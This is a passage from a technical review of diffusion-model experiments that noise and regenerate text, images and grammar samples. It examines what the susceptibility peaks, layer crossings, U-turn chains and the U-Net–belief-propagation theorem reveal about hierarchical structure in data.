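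To test the theory, they simulated trees with nine levels and 512 leaves, using 256 originals and 256 runs per original. A finite tree can't have an infinite correlation length, but χ peaked at ε* ≈ 0.74, where the class is lost. At the peak, the correlation fell roughly as 1/r with distance r across the whole sample, and at other noise levels it fell faster. When they rescaled the distances by the predicted ξ, the curves for different noise levels coincided. With masking, both χ and the correlation length peaked at a masking fraction of about 0.3, again at the class transition.

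Because the correlation declines as 1/r, χ grows slowly with the size of the sample. Each doubling of the distance adds twice as many leaves as the previous doubling, but with half the correlation, so every level of the tree adds about the same amount to χ.

### Blocks of words

For text, Sclocchi and colleagues used a masked diffusion language model and WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens and regenerated each one 50 times at every masking fraction. The correlation length and the susceptibility both peaked at a masking fraction of about 0.6, where the correlation length reached 7 to 8 tokens.

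Part of this could come from the model filling each gap consistently, but at that masking fraction the gaps (unbroken runs of masked tokens) average only 2.5 tokens. Two masked tokens seven positions apart fall in the same gap less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶). Correlations at that distance must therefore mostly extend across words that the model could see and did not change.

One of the passages describes a battle in the Korean War. With a tenth of the tokens masked, "food" became "tanks" and "mortar" became "artillery" in one place, but the story stayed the same. With half masked, the text still described a battle, but the border was now secure. With 90% masked, the text was about a burial site and the storage of firearms.

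The same passage shows that the model itself can create linked changes. With half the tokens masked, it wrote the non-word "repulseated" in two sentences. An exact model would almost never do this, and the measure counts such errors the same way as a change of meaning.

#### The cut-off at ten tokens

The text version of χ includes only pairs of tokens up to ten positions apart. Sclocchi and colleagues set this limit because they masked a fixed number of tokens in each run. If one token is masked, slightly fewer masks are left for the others, which creates a small negative correlation between all pairs.

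These small correlations add up. Suppose exactly 64 of 128 tokens are masked, and each masked token changes with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The full sum then gives χ = 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 instead of 1. The cut-off at ten positions keeps at most 20 of the 127 other tokens in each token's sum, so it removes at least 84% of the error.

However, the cut-off also removes real long-range correlations. A correlation of 0.02 with each of 100 more distant tokens would add 2 to χ. If text behaved like the grammar at its transition, the first ten positions would cover about half of the levels in a passage of 128 tokens, and the cut-off would leave out about half of the correlated changes.

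The Korean passage contains a link of this kind. With 70% of the tokens masked, "North Korean" became "North Americans" near the beginning, and "North Koreans" became "North Americans" about 70 words later. The two changes clearly belong together, but the cut-off excludes the pair. Masking each token independently would prevent the negative correlations, so researchers could include every pair.

The cut-off doesn't explain the whole result, because the correlation length also peaked near 0.6. Sclocchi and colleagues treat the peak as evidence of a phase transition, but the passages have no class labels, so there is no separate measurement of when the topic is lost. Kang and colleagues, using other passages and models, found the layer crossing for text near a masking fraction of 0.8, and also place the susceptibility peak at large masking fractions. In both estimates, the change comes after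 more than half the text is masked, but the exact fraction differs.

### Patches of a photograph

Pixels are too small to serve as tokens, since almost every pixel changes slightly in every run. Sclocchi and colleagues therefore cropped each picture to 224 × 224 pixels, divided it into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and took CLIP's last-layer representation of each patch, a list of 768 numbers. For images, σ_i is the distance between patch i's representations in the original and regenerated pictures, so it measures both whether and how much the patch changed.

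The image experiment used 344 ImageNet pictures, with 128 runs each, and a diffusion model that received no class label. The susceptibility peaked between 0.6T and 0.7T, and the correlations extended across the whole grid. The similarity of the class scores dropped sharply near 0.6T. Unlike in text, then, a separate measurement places the loss of the class close to the peak. In the example pictures, new objects appeared as groups of neighbouring patches that changed together.

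Sclocchi and colleagues rightly describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. They report that the correlation declines as a power of the distance, as it does in the grammar. But patches in the same row are one to six steps apart, too short a range to distinguish a power law from other gradual declines. They didn't test the predicted exponent ν on text or images. The position of the peak doesn't test the theory either, because it depends on rules that nobody knows for photographs.

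CLIP may also contribute to the correlations. Its layers mix information across all patches, so the representation of an untouched patch of grass can change when a dog next to it becomes a cat. Researchers could measure this effect by pasting a new object into one corner of a photograph and checking how much the representations of the other patches change. As a second check, they could use a network whose patch representations depend only on nearby pixels.

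### A peak without parts

Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that their results directly support a hierarchical structure in text and images. However, their Gaussian control had no classes, and a calculation for data with many classes but no parts suggests that χ can peak without a hierarchy.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common groups of sequences, each sequence consisting of 128 values that are +1 or −1. Every group has its own random pattern, and each value matches the pattern with probability 0.9, independently of the others. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* analyses data of this kind with two groups. Let R be the probability that the regenerated sample returns to the original's group, and assume that noise strong enough to make the group uncertain redraws everything else. Then approximately

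χ = 1 + 127 · 0.8⁴ · R(1 − R) / (1 − 0.8²R²)

χ is 1 when the group always survives, rises to about 17 when the group survives in 63% of runs, and falls to 1.05 at full noise, where R is 1/1,000. The peak appears at the class transition even though these sequences contain no reusable parts.

This example doesn't fully match the experiments, because its correlations are equally strong at all distances, while those in text and photographs weaken with distance. But real data could combine groups with ordinary correlations between neighbours, so a peak and a gradual decline could still occur together without a tree.

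A stricter test would use the shape of the tree. In a tree with eight leaves and two children per symbol, leaves 3 and 4 share a parent, while leaves 4 and 5 meet only at the root. The leaves in each pair are adjacent, but under the grammar, the first pair should change together more often. Averaging over all pairs at the same distance hides this difference.

Researchers could run the test on text by comparing neighbouring words inside a phrase with neighbouring words on either side of a clause boundary. For photographs, they could compare patches within one object with equally distant patches on either side of its outline. Sclocchi and colleagues suggest that future work interpret the text blocks in terms of grammar and context. Until someone makes these comparisons, the blocks show that changes are linked, but not that the linked changes correspond to phrases or objects.

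### Distances that depend on the network

The network's architecture can also determine how far correlations reach. Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, explains the growth of long-range structure without any hierarchy, for networks that compute each pixel from a small window and treat every position alike. In these networks, when the noise falls to a critical level, broad waves stop fading and start to grow, forming a pattern over long distances.

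In the simplest example, the data consist of two pictures, one with every pixel at +1 and the other with every pixel at −1. Ignoring random fluctuations, Ambrogioni's formula gives a critical signal fraction of 0.055 for a window of 3 × 3 pixels and 0.020 for one of 5 × 5. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the network. In EDM2, a trained ImageNet model, the correlation length within the emerging picture also grew rapidly over a narrow range of noise.

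*Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) derives a correlation length proportional to the width of the network's window. The length grows from zero during generation and then levels off. Zhang and colleagues produced a visible example with DiT-XL by letting each patch use only nearby patches throughout generation. The result was small dogs merging into one another, each about as large as the permitted neighbourhood.

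These studies measure correlations within a picture as it forms, not correlations between changes, so they don't directly contradict the results of Sclocchi and colleagues. But they show that a correlation length measured with a single network may partly reflect that network. Repeating the noise-then-denoise experiment with several window sizes would separate the network's influence from the data's. If the correlation length comes from the data, it should stop changing once the window is large enough.

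Separate evidence suggests that distant parts of a picture matter most at intermediate noise. In *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide a picture into a small region A, a ring B around it, and the rest, C. They ask how much C reveals about A once B is known. If this information decays exponentially as the ring gets wider, the length scale of that decay is the Markov length. A short Markov length means a network can denoise A using only its surroundings.

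On handwritten digits, long-range information appeared around t = 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with small windows failed at roughly the same time but worked well at lower and higher noise. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable interval in DiT-XL by allowing unrestricted attention during only part of generation. The pictures were most recognisable when that part was centred near t = 0.4.

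Hu and colleagues also explain why the ordinary correlation between two noisy pixels can't reveal such a transition. Independent noise on each pixel can only reduce the information that one pixel carries about another, so this correlation has no peak at intermediate noise. The susceptibility avoids this problem because it compares the original with the regenerated sample. However, a long Markov length and a peak in χ can both occur whenever distant parts of a sample depend on the same uncertain choice, so neither requires a tree.

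### Proteins and other data

Protein designers make variants of existing proteins by adding noise and then denoising, which they call partial diffusion. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* extended RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that generates protein structures, to improve proteins designed to bind a particular target. *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* applied partial diffusion to proteins that bind snake toxins, adding noise for 10 or 20 of 50 steps and generating about 2,000 variants per target. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* offers partial diffusion as a standard tool with an adjustable noise level.

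These projects select variants that are likely to bind well and don't measure which features survive. The closest result is in *Dissecting AlphaFold2’s capabilities with limited sequence information*, where the structures varied more as the number of partial steps rose from 1 to 5 to 10.

Proteins would be a good test of the block prediction because biologists already know many of their parts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that forms helices and strands, which make up larger domains. Partial diffusion in Ovo keeps the chain's length and order, so each amino acid in the original has a counterpart in the variant. Researchers could align the two structures, use each amino acid's displacement as σ_i, and check whether the blocks match known helices or domains.

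No comparable measurement of χ appears to exist for proteins, audio or video. A measurement in proteins would have to allow for neighbouring amino acids being physically attached and moving together even if no larger part has changed. It would help to compare pairs of amino acids within a helix with pairs the same distance apart along the chain but on either side of a helix's end.

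## Repeating the step many times

A single noise-then-denoise run shows only whether a feature survives being noised once. In May 2026, Kang and colleagues introduced U-turn chains to study how many runs a feature would survive, and whether a long series of small changes could turn any valid sample into any other. In a U-turn chain, each regenerated sample becomes the original for the next run.

Comparing the sample after n steps with the first one, layer by layer, gives each layer a similarity curve that starts at 1 and falls as the samples drift. If the curve falls slowly, the features at that layer persist through many steps. If it levels off above the value for unrelated samples, the chain keeps some information about the first sample no matter how many steps it runs.

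Repeatedly noising and regenerating a sample is an older idea than diffusion models. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) proved that alternating between corrupting a sample and drawing from a learned denoiser produces a chain that converges to the model's estimate of the data distribution. *GSNs* (2015) added that corrupting a sample several times before denoising it should make the chain move faster and get stuck less often. The denoiser would then need more capacity, because more originals could have produced the corrupted version.

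### How single steps add up

For Gaussian data, every step multiplies a component's correlation with the original by the same factor, so a correlation of ρ after one step becomes ρⁿ after n steps. At a signal fraction of 0.9, one step leaves a correlation of 0.999 for a component with variance 100 and 0.90 for one with variance 1. Both survive a single step well, but the high-variance component takes about 624 steps to lose half its correlation, while the low-variance one takes only seven.

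*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) proves a general version of this for exact models. The feature that lasts longest is the one that can be predicted best from the noisy sample. Each step multiplies that feature's correlation with its starting value by the square of its correlation with the prediction. The feature can be which group the sample belongs to, as well as a broad wave. In the earlier example with two Gaussian groups, a sample returned to its own group 99.8% of the time when the noisy centres were three standard deviations from the midpoint. A chain at that noise level would change group about once in 500 steps.

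With Gaussian noise, any clean sample could have produced any noisy one, however improbably. An exact chain can therefore reach every possible sample eventually, though this may take extremely long. Masking, however, leaves the visible tokens fixed during a step, so a chain that takes small steps may be unable to reach some samples.

### When small steps get stuck

The small grammar from the section on parts shows how this happens. It has 24 valid samples, each with four leaves. Suppose we start from 1 2 1 3, and each step masks one leaf and refills it according to the rules. In the first step, the first two leaves can't change, because every alternative breaks a rule. The third can become 3, and the fourth can become 2. Repeated steps can reach only ten of the 24 samples. These ten include all three classes, but none begins with 3. The other 14 samples form a separate set.

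Masking two leaves at a time makes it possible to move between the two sets. The pairs 1 2 and 3 1 both come from the hidden part K, so a step that masks the first two leaves can replace one pair with the other. Single-leaf changes can't do this, however many are made, because the intermediate samples are invalid.

Kang and colleagues simulated this in larger grammars with 16 leaves, using exact belief propagation as the denoiser. When the rule density f was high, single-leaf chains lost all trace of the starting sample. When f was low, their similarity to it levelled off at a higher value. Chains took longest to reach their final similarity at intermediate f. Strict grammars (low f) split the samples into small sets that a chain explores quickly, and permissive grammars (high f) connect the samples well. Near the boundary between the two, the sets are large but have few connections, so chains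 take a long time to explore them.

### Deriving the trapping threshold

Kang and colleagues locate the boundary by asking how many new changes become possible, on average, after one accepted change. If the average is above 1, the chain can spread through the whole dataset, but if it is below 1, the chain runs out of possible changes.

The first ingredient is the number of symbols that fit at one leaf when all the other leaves stay fixed. In a deep tree with a large vocabulary, there are on average f alternatives that leave the leaf's parent unchanged. Another f² alternatives change the parent but not the grandparent, f³ change both but nothing higher, and so on. Together with the current symbol, this makes

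1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1−f)

which Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, derived while studying how much text a network needs to learn such a grammar.

Suppose leaf i has just changed, and let ℓ be the level of its lowest common ancestor with another leaf j, where the leaves are at level 0.

1. The change at i affects the options at j only if it reaches level ℓ−1, just below the common ancestor. A fraction f^(ℓ−1) of accepted changes reach that far.
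2. A change at j must also reach level ℓ−1 to depend on what happened at i. On average, j has f^ℓ + f^(ℓ+1) + … = f^ℓ/(1−f) alternatives that do.
3. For each i, there are s^ℓ − s^(ℓ−1) leaves j whose common ancestor with i is at level ℓ.

Multiplying these three numbers and adding up the levels gives the average number of newly opened changes:

n(f) = Σ (s^ℓ − s^(ℓ−1)) · f^(2ℓ−1)/(1−f) = f(s−1) / [(1−sf²)(1−f)]

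The sum is finite as long as sf² is below 1. For groups of two, setting n(f) = 1 gives 2f³ − 2f² − 2f + 1 = 0, so the threshold is f ≈ 0.40. At f = 0.3, each accepted change opens about 0.52 new ones, and at f = 0.5 it opens two. Kang and colleagues also approximate the threshold as 1/s − 1/s² for large s. At s = 2 this gives 0.25, which is much too low.

This is an estimate because it treats the newly opened changes as independent. It also assumes an infinitely deep tree and a large vocabulary. The small grammar has f = 2/3, well above the threshold, yet its samples form two separate sets. For their simulated trees, Kang and colleagues use a longer formula that accounts for the finite depth and vocabulary and excludes changes that were already possible. The slowest chains occurred near the threshold this formula gives.

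### Which level loses its memory first

A second threshold determines whether the hidden symbols high in the tree change faster or slower than the leaves. Suppose a small fraction of the symbols at one level have changed. Each parent has s children and therefore s chances to change, and each changed child changes it with probability f. The fraction of changed symbols one level up is then sf times as large. High levels change more slowly if sf is below 1 and faster if it is above 1, so the order reverses at

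f = 1/s

or 0.5 for groups of two. The same product determined whether the class could survive noise in a deep tree.

With single-leaf steps and groups of two, there are thus three regimes. Below f ≈ 0.40 the chain gets stuck. Between 0.40 and 0.50 it moves freely but the high levels keep their memory longest, and above 0.50 the high levels lose theirs first. Changing more leaves per step also moves a grammar from one regime to another. Kang and colleagues illustrate the regimes with trees of 256 leaves:

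| Rule density f | Leaves masked per step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 | Every level keeps some memory of the start |
| 0.22 | 35 | All memory disappears, most slowly at high levels |
| 0.50 | 1 | All memory disappears, fastest at high levels |

The grammar in the second row is stricter than in the first, but steps of 35 leaves are large enough to keep the chain from getting stuck. Larger steps reverse the order of the levels even in strict grammars. This reversal is the same layer crossing that occurs in an ordinary noise-then-denoise run, since the first step of any chain is such a run.

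A simulation can't run forever, so a chain that seems stuck may only be slow. Kang and colleagues compared chains that had masked 10,000 leaves in total with chains that had masked 100,000, or about 39 and 390 times the number of leaves in the sample. The map of stuck and free chains looked much the same at both lengths.

### Chains on text

For natural language, Kang and colleagues ran 64 chains from each of their 256 passages from Dolma, a large collection of English text. The diffusion model was a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of LLaDA, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The probe network was Mistral 7B.

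When each step masked a single token, the similarity fell slowly at every layer. It fell most slowly at the deeper of the early and middle layers, which probably represent more abstract content. With more masking, the similarity fell faster at every layer, and at high masking fractions the order of the layers from slowest to fastest reversed.

Long chains damage the text, so Kang and colleagues also measured the similarity after a single step at many masking fractions. The layers changed order near a fraction of 0.8, whether the researchers included all of Mistral's layers or only the first 15. They saw a similar reversal with Dream 7B, another masked diffusion model. Dream's training data include Dolma, and LLaDA's are not public. Neither experiment therefore used text that was certain to be absent from the model's training data, and memorised passages would make features seem more durable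 than they are.

#### Is natural language in the stuck regime?

Kang and colleagues use the masking fraction of the reversal to place natural language on the map they made for the grammar, and find that it falls in the stuck region. This result depends on the grammar being a good stand-in for English. Their map is for a tree with eight levels and groups of two, whereas sentences have irregular trees, and a different tree would move the boundaries.

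The chains are long enough to show that memory fades slowly, but too short to show that it would never disappear. Mistral's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, begins to rise sharply after about 300 masked tokens in total, so Kang and colleagues limited their chains to about that length. At that limit, each position in a passage of 128 tokens has been masked only 2.3 times on average, compared with at least 39 times in the simulations used for the map. With single-token steps, about 12 of the 128 tokens have never been masked, and these account for some of the remaining similarity. At a masking fraction of 0.8, a chain reaches the limit after three steps.

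In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran much longer chains, of up to 10,000 steps, with BERT and similar models. Each step masked one token and refilled it. These models give every token some probability, so the chains can in principle reach any text, but some stayed near one topic for hundreds or thousands of steps before moving on. Sana and colleagues also varied the temperature, since a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Below about 1.5 to 2, chains from two unrelated passages usually failed to merge within 10,000 steps, even though the researchers coordinated the chains' random choices to help them meet. Kang and colleagues ran LLaDA at a temperature of 1, so one would expect slow movement.

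But a chain can also get stuck because of the model rather than the language. Sana and colleagues examined sequences of 100 tokens, 90 of which were exclamation marks. In all 200 arrangements they tried, at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the next step tended to add more exclamation marks. They conclude that the time a chain takes to escape from this region of mostly exclamation marks grows exponentially with sequence length. Real English has no such region, so a chain's long memory isn't by itself evidence of structure in the data.

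#### The same pattern without parts

Even with a perfect model, the text results would not require a hierarchy of parts. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 groups of sequences, and each of a sequence's 128 values matches its group's random pattern with probability 0.9. If each step masks one value, the other 127 identify the group almost with certainty. Over many steps, the individual values lose about a third of their correlation with their starting values, while the group practically never changes. The group is the most abstract feature, and it lasts longest because the chain gets stuck in it.

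The order of the features in a single step also reverses at high masking fractions. With half the values masked, the group survives almost every time, and the average correlation of the values is 0.82. With 124 of the 128 masked, the group survives in less than 1% of runs, but the average correlation is still about 0.04 because the four visible values can't change. A few visible tokens are rarely enough to identify a group or topic. A crossing in masked text is therefore weaker evidence for a hierarchy than a crossing in photographs, where noise affects every pixel.

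The masking fraction at which the order reverses could still be informative. In this example it is around 0.9, but it would change if there were more groups or if they were less distinct. To use it as evidence for the grammar, researchers would have to measure the rule density of real text separately and check whether that density predicts a reversal at 0.8.

### Chains on photographs

The image experiment ran 20 chains of 100 steps from each of 20 ImageNet validation pictures at each noise level. The main results are for noise times of 0.1T, 0.4T and 0.8T. If the model uses the linear schedule, these correspond to signal fractions of about 0.90, 0.20 and 0.0015.

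At 0.1T, similarity to the original fell quickly in the early layers and much more slowly in the deep layers. At 0.4T, it fell faster in every layer, and the curves were closer together. At 0.8T, the order reversed, but the deep layers were only slightly below the early ones, and the similarities were already below about 0.1.

The result at 0.1T is clear, but it doesn't distinguish between the competing explanations, because the Gaussian account also predicts that early layers drift faster under light noise.

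The reversal at 0.8T needs more caution, because similarities there are so low that a small difference between the layers' baselines could produce it. Kang and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it over all 100 steps. At heavy noise, nearly all of that area comes from the tail, where a difference in baseline would matter most. After many steps at 0.8T, the pictures should be unrelated to the original, so each layer's final similarity should approximate its baseline. Subtracting that value from the layer's curve would show whether the reversal remains.

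#### What the first step shows

The first step of each chain is less vulnerable to this problem and can be compared directly with the ImageNet experiment of Sclocchi and colleagues. Kang and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of the first three layers from that of the last three and found that the difference changes sign as noise increases, so the layer crossing also appears without the class scores. Early layers change first, and heavier noise eventually affects every layer.

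This supports the existence of the crossing but is weak evidence of how sharp it is. Sclocchi and colleagues saw the sharp drop in the class scores, which the new analysis leaves out, and used 10,000 pictures. Kang and colleagues tested only six noise levels above zero, most of them 200 steps apart, and located the crossing by drawing a straight line between neighbouring levels, so a change that took 20 steps could look the same as one that took 150. With 20 pictures, a few unusual ones could also shift the crossing point.

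It is also not a fully independent replication, because both experiments used an ImageNet diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol and the same type of classifier. A stricter test would use a few hundred pictures, noise levels 20 or 30 steps apart around T/2, and a different generator.

### When model error looks like memory loss

A chain feeds each output back into the model, so small errors can build up. Similarity to the original falls both when the text turns into nonsense and when the chain moves to a different but valid text, so the layer curves alone can't show which has happened.

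An exact chain that starts from the data distribution keeps following it, so its average perplexity should stay the same however long it runs. The measured perplexity instead rises sharply after 300 masked tokens, which is a direct sign of error. Kang and colleagues avoid the largest errors by keeping the chains short, but smaller errors may have affected the layers before the text became visibly worse.

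They don't report a similar check for photographs, where the risk may be greater. A chain of 100 steps at 0.4T takes 40,000 denoising steps, compared with 1,000 for generating one picture from pure noise. Comparing the last pictures in the chains with ordinary photographs, for example by FID, would show whether they still follow the data distribution.

Masked models can have a more basic problem: their predictions may not all fit one distribution over texts. Sana and colleagues tested for this by replacing two words of a text in either order. If the predictions are consistent, both orders give the same overall change in probability. The two orders agree exactly for GPT-2, which writes from left to right. In the five masked models tested, including BERT and RoBERTa, they typically disagreed by a factor of about two. Detailed balance can't hold exactly for a model with such inconsistent predictions.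 Sana and colleagues did not test LLaDA or Dream, but both also learned by filling in masked tokens.

Chen and colleagues remove the error by noising and denoising a sample to propose a new one, then accepting or rejecting the proposal with a probability that compensates for the model's mistakes. The chain then keeps the correct distribution even if the model is inaccurate, although it rejects more proposals and moves more slowly when the model is bad. The correction requires a formula for the relative probability of any two samples. Statisticians have one for the problems Chen and colleagues study, but nobody has one for photographs or English text.

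The grammar does have such a formula, since all its valid samples are equally likely. Researchers could train a diffusion model on samples from the grammar, run chains with it, and compare them with chains that use exact belief propagation. Any difference in how fast the levels become independent of their starting values would be due to the model. For this reason, Kang and colleagues suggest using synthetic languages to study how errors build up.

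## What the results say about internal representations

The layer crossing could support three claims: that photographs have a hierarchical structure, that the layers of the probe network follow that structure, and that the diffusion model represents it internally. Each claim needs its own evidence. The evidence for the first is suggestive, because a hierarchy of parts would explain the crossing, but simpler data might produce it too.

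Sclocchi and colleagues compute the layer-similarity curves by feeding finished pictures into ConvNeXt and comparing ConvNeXt's activations, and Kang and colleagues do the same with their U-turn chains. The curves don't measure the diffusion model's activations, so any other method that produced the same pictures would give the same curves.

For the small grammar with 24 valid samples, for example, one program could regenerate a sample by belief propagation, working out probabilities for the hidden parts K, M and N. Another could store all 24 samples in a table, calculate how well each fits the noisy sample, and pick one with the corresponding probability. Both programs draw from p(x_0 | x_t), so no noise-then-denoise experiment could tell them apart, even though the table contains no hidden parts.

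Larger grammars have far too many samples for a table. A grammar with 16 symbols, four rules per symbol, groups of two and seven levels can produce about 5 × 10⁷⁷. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) tested how much of such a grammar diffusion models learn from limited training sets. The test checked which levels of rules were obeyed by 1,024 samples from each trained model. The models learned the low-level rules first. With medium-sized training sets, their samples were locally consistent but did not fit together as a whole.

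According to *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the training data needed to learn the rules up to level ℓ grows as vm^(ℓ+1). For the seven-level grammar, this gives 256 samples for the lowest level and about a million for all seven, up to a constant factor. A network that can generate new valid samples after seeing a million of the 5 × 10⁷⁷ that exist must have captured the rules in some compressed form. This is better evidence of an internal hierarchy than the similarity curves, but it doesn't show how the network represents the rules.

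### A classifier trained on the grammar

Sclocchi and colleagues tested the claim about probe networks on data with a known hierarchy, using the same seven-level grammar (L = 7, s = 2, v = 16, m = 4), which produces samples of 128 leaves. They trained a convolutional network with seven layers, one per level, to predict the class from the leaves. It fit all 300,000 training examples and classified 99.2% of new samples correctly.

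They then corrupted held-out samples, regenerated them with exact belief propagation, and compared the classifier's activations at each layer. The layers showed the same crossing as the survival probabilities of the hidden symbols. The experiment used no diffusion network, so denoising errors can't explain the result.

The agreement is only qualitative. Sclocchi and colleagues show the classifier's curves beside survival curves for a different grammar, which has ten levels and 32 symbols. In a deep tree, the theory predicts the class transition at a noise level ε of 0.80 for the grammar with 16 symbols and 0.73 for the one with 32. Comparing each layer with the hidden symbols at the same level of the same grammar would be more informative.

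The network also had an advantage over ConvNeXt because its structure matched the tree that generated the data. Nobody knows the corresponding tree for photographs, if there is one. The experiment makes it plausible that a classifier's layers would follow such a hierarchy, but it can't show that photographs have one.

### How a U-Net resembles belief propagation

The diffusion model in the ImageNet experiments is a U-Net, a convolutional network with two halves. The down path shrinks the picture in stages, so each number describes a larger region. The up path enlarges it back to full size. Skip connections carry results from each stage of the down path directly to the stage of the same size on the up path.

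Sclocchi and colleagues point out that belief propagation has a layout similar to a U-Net's. Its upward messages correspond to the U-Net's down path, which carries information from pixels to large regions and is called "down" because resolution decreases along it. Its downward messages correspond to the up path, and the skip connections could supply the upward messages needed to compute the downward ones.

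Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, turned this resemblance into a theorem. Mei first posted the proof in April 2024. The construction uses logarithms of probabilities, so that combining evidence means adding numbers:

1. On the down path, each symbol's unit works out what its own evidence implies about the parent. Pooling adds up these contributions from all the children.
2. At the lowest resolution, the network holds the combined evidence about the class.
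3. On the up path, each unit takes the parent's total, subtracts its own earlier contribution, works out what the rest implies about its own symbol, and adds its own evidence back.

The subtraction prevents double counting. If the evidence for one value of the parent totals 5 and a child contributed 2 of it, only the remaining 3 is new information for that child. The skip connections carry the contribution to subtract and the evidence to add back. At the leaves, the network converts the totals into probabilities and returns the average clean value, which is what a denoiser should predict.

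### Why the theorem doesn't describe a trained network

Mei proves that suitable weights exist and that, with enough data, the weights with the lowest training error give nearly optimal predictions. Real training adjusts the weights step by step and may not find them. Even if the predictions are nearly optimal, the network could have reached them by another method, as the table of 24 samples did. Sclocchi and colleagues leave open whether trained U-Nets approximate belief propagation.

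The theorem also doesn't cover the Random Hierarchy Model. The theorem assumes that a parent's children are independent once the parent is known, and that every combination of parent and child is possible. In the small grammar, the hidden part K becomes either 1 2 or 3 1. If its two leaves were independent, K would also produce 1 1 and 3 2, which the grammar forbids.

The guarantee also requires impractically large networks. Part of Mei's error bound depends on the width D of the small networks inside the U-Net. For a tree with seven levels, groups of two and 16 symbols, D would have to be at least 3 × 10¹⁴ to bring that part below 1, even if the bound's unspecified constant is 1. Much narrower networks may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

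Zhang and colleagues also observed a sudden loss of the class in DiT-XL, a transformer with no down path or up path, so this loss does not require a U-Net.

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, by Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), provides evidence from trained networks, which a proof of capacity does not. They trained four-layer transformers to fill in one masked leaf in sequences from a similar grammar with four levels, four symbols and 16 leaves. After training on 131,072 sequences, a transformer was as accurate as exact belief propagation. Its predicted probabilities also closely matched those from belief propagation, even on random sequences unlike the training data, though with more scatter.

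The researchers then froze the network and trained small readouts, each on 16,384 labelled examples, to identify a leaf's hidden ancestors from the network's activations. A readout from the first layer could identify the leaf's parent but was worse at identifying higher ancestors. Each additional layer let the readouts identify ancestors one level higher in the tree. The readouts for different layers had the same training data, so the differences between layers must come from the transformer.

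This is good evidence that a network can learn to represent a hierarchy by filling in blanks, which is also how masked diffusion models learn. But only one leaf in 16 was missing, so the test provides little evidence about heavy masking, where the class becomes uncertain. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues also show how a four-layer transformer could perform belief propagation, but they don't claim that theirs works exactly that way.

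### A sparse code inside a denoiser

Photographs have no known hidden symbols, so researchers have to find out what a diffusion model's activations respond to. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) examines a U-Net with about 13 million parameters, trained without labels to denoise 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures. Its middle block has 512 channels, each of which responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Averaging each channel over all positions, and then over many draws of noise, gives a code of 512 numbers for each picture.

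The code is sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are close to zero. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measure this with

(Σ a_i)² / (512 · Σ a_i²)

where a_i is the average activation of channel i. The result is 1 if all channels are equally active, and 0.25 if a quarter are equally active and the rest are silent. Typical values were 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 100 to 150 active channels. Some channels responded to most pictures, while others responded to only a few, such as those with dog faces or a bird on a branch.

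More noise mainly made the numbers in the code larger and hardly changed their proportions, except at very low noise, where the code collapsed towards zero. The proportions were more stable in the middle block than in any other. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new pictures with the same code as a photograph, the pictures shared its broad layout and many of its details, though the details could appear in different places.

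A clustering algorithm grouped the pictures by overall scene more than by object. It grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and one cluster contained both athletes and dogs on grass. Even when it started from the ImageNet classes, it moved pictures out of them into similar scene-based groups.

These findings partly agree with the noise-then-denoise results. The denoiser's code represents broad layout stably, and in Li and Chen's car pictures the background survived more noise than the colour. But the ImageNet class doesn't seem to be at the top of any hierarchy in this denoiser. Unlike ConvNeXt's late layers, the denoiser's code might change very little if a dog changed breed but kept its pose.

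The stability of the code doesn't show how much noise a feature can survive, because the code averages activations over many noisy copies of an image, whereas a noise-then-denoise run has to work from one. Averaging a hundred noisy copies of a photograph, for example, reduces the noise to a tenth of that in a single copy.

### Why the class is easiest to read at intermediate noise

Several groups have used a diffusion model's activations to classify pictures and found that this works best when the input contains some noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*. They measure feature quality by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the activations. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose and then fell as noise increased.

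A noisier picture can't contain more information about its class, so the peak must mean that the information becomes easier to read. In their theory, each class varies mainly along its own few directions, with variance 1. Along the other classes' directions it has a small variance δ², which represents details irrelevant to its class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the denoiser is sure of the class, it keeps these fractions of the noisy values:

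1/(1 + σ²) for class-related directions, and δ²/(δ² + σ²) for irrelevant ones

For Gaussian components with variances of 1 and δ², these fractions are also the correlations that remain after noising and denoising. At moderate noise, the denoiser therefore suppresses irrelevant detail while keeping most of what identifies the class. At heavier noise, it can no longer determine which class's directions to keep, and this advantage disappears.

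For example, with three classes, δ = 0.2 and no noise, the class-related part of the denoiser's output has 12.5 times the energy of the rest. At σ = 0.5, the ratio is 72.5 if the denoiser is certain of the class. At very heavy noise, the ratio falls to 0.5 because the output is spread equally over all three classes' directions.

This theory fits the loss of details at light noise and of the class at heavier noise, but it can't explain a layer crossing. In the theory, irrelevant details always have less variance than class-related features, so they disappear first, and an ear or a patch of colour could not outlast the class.

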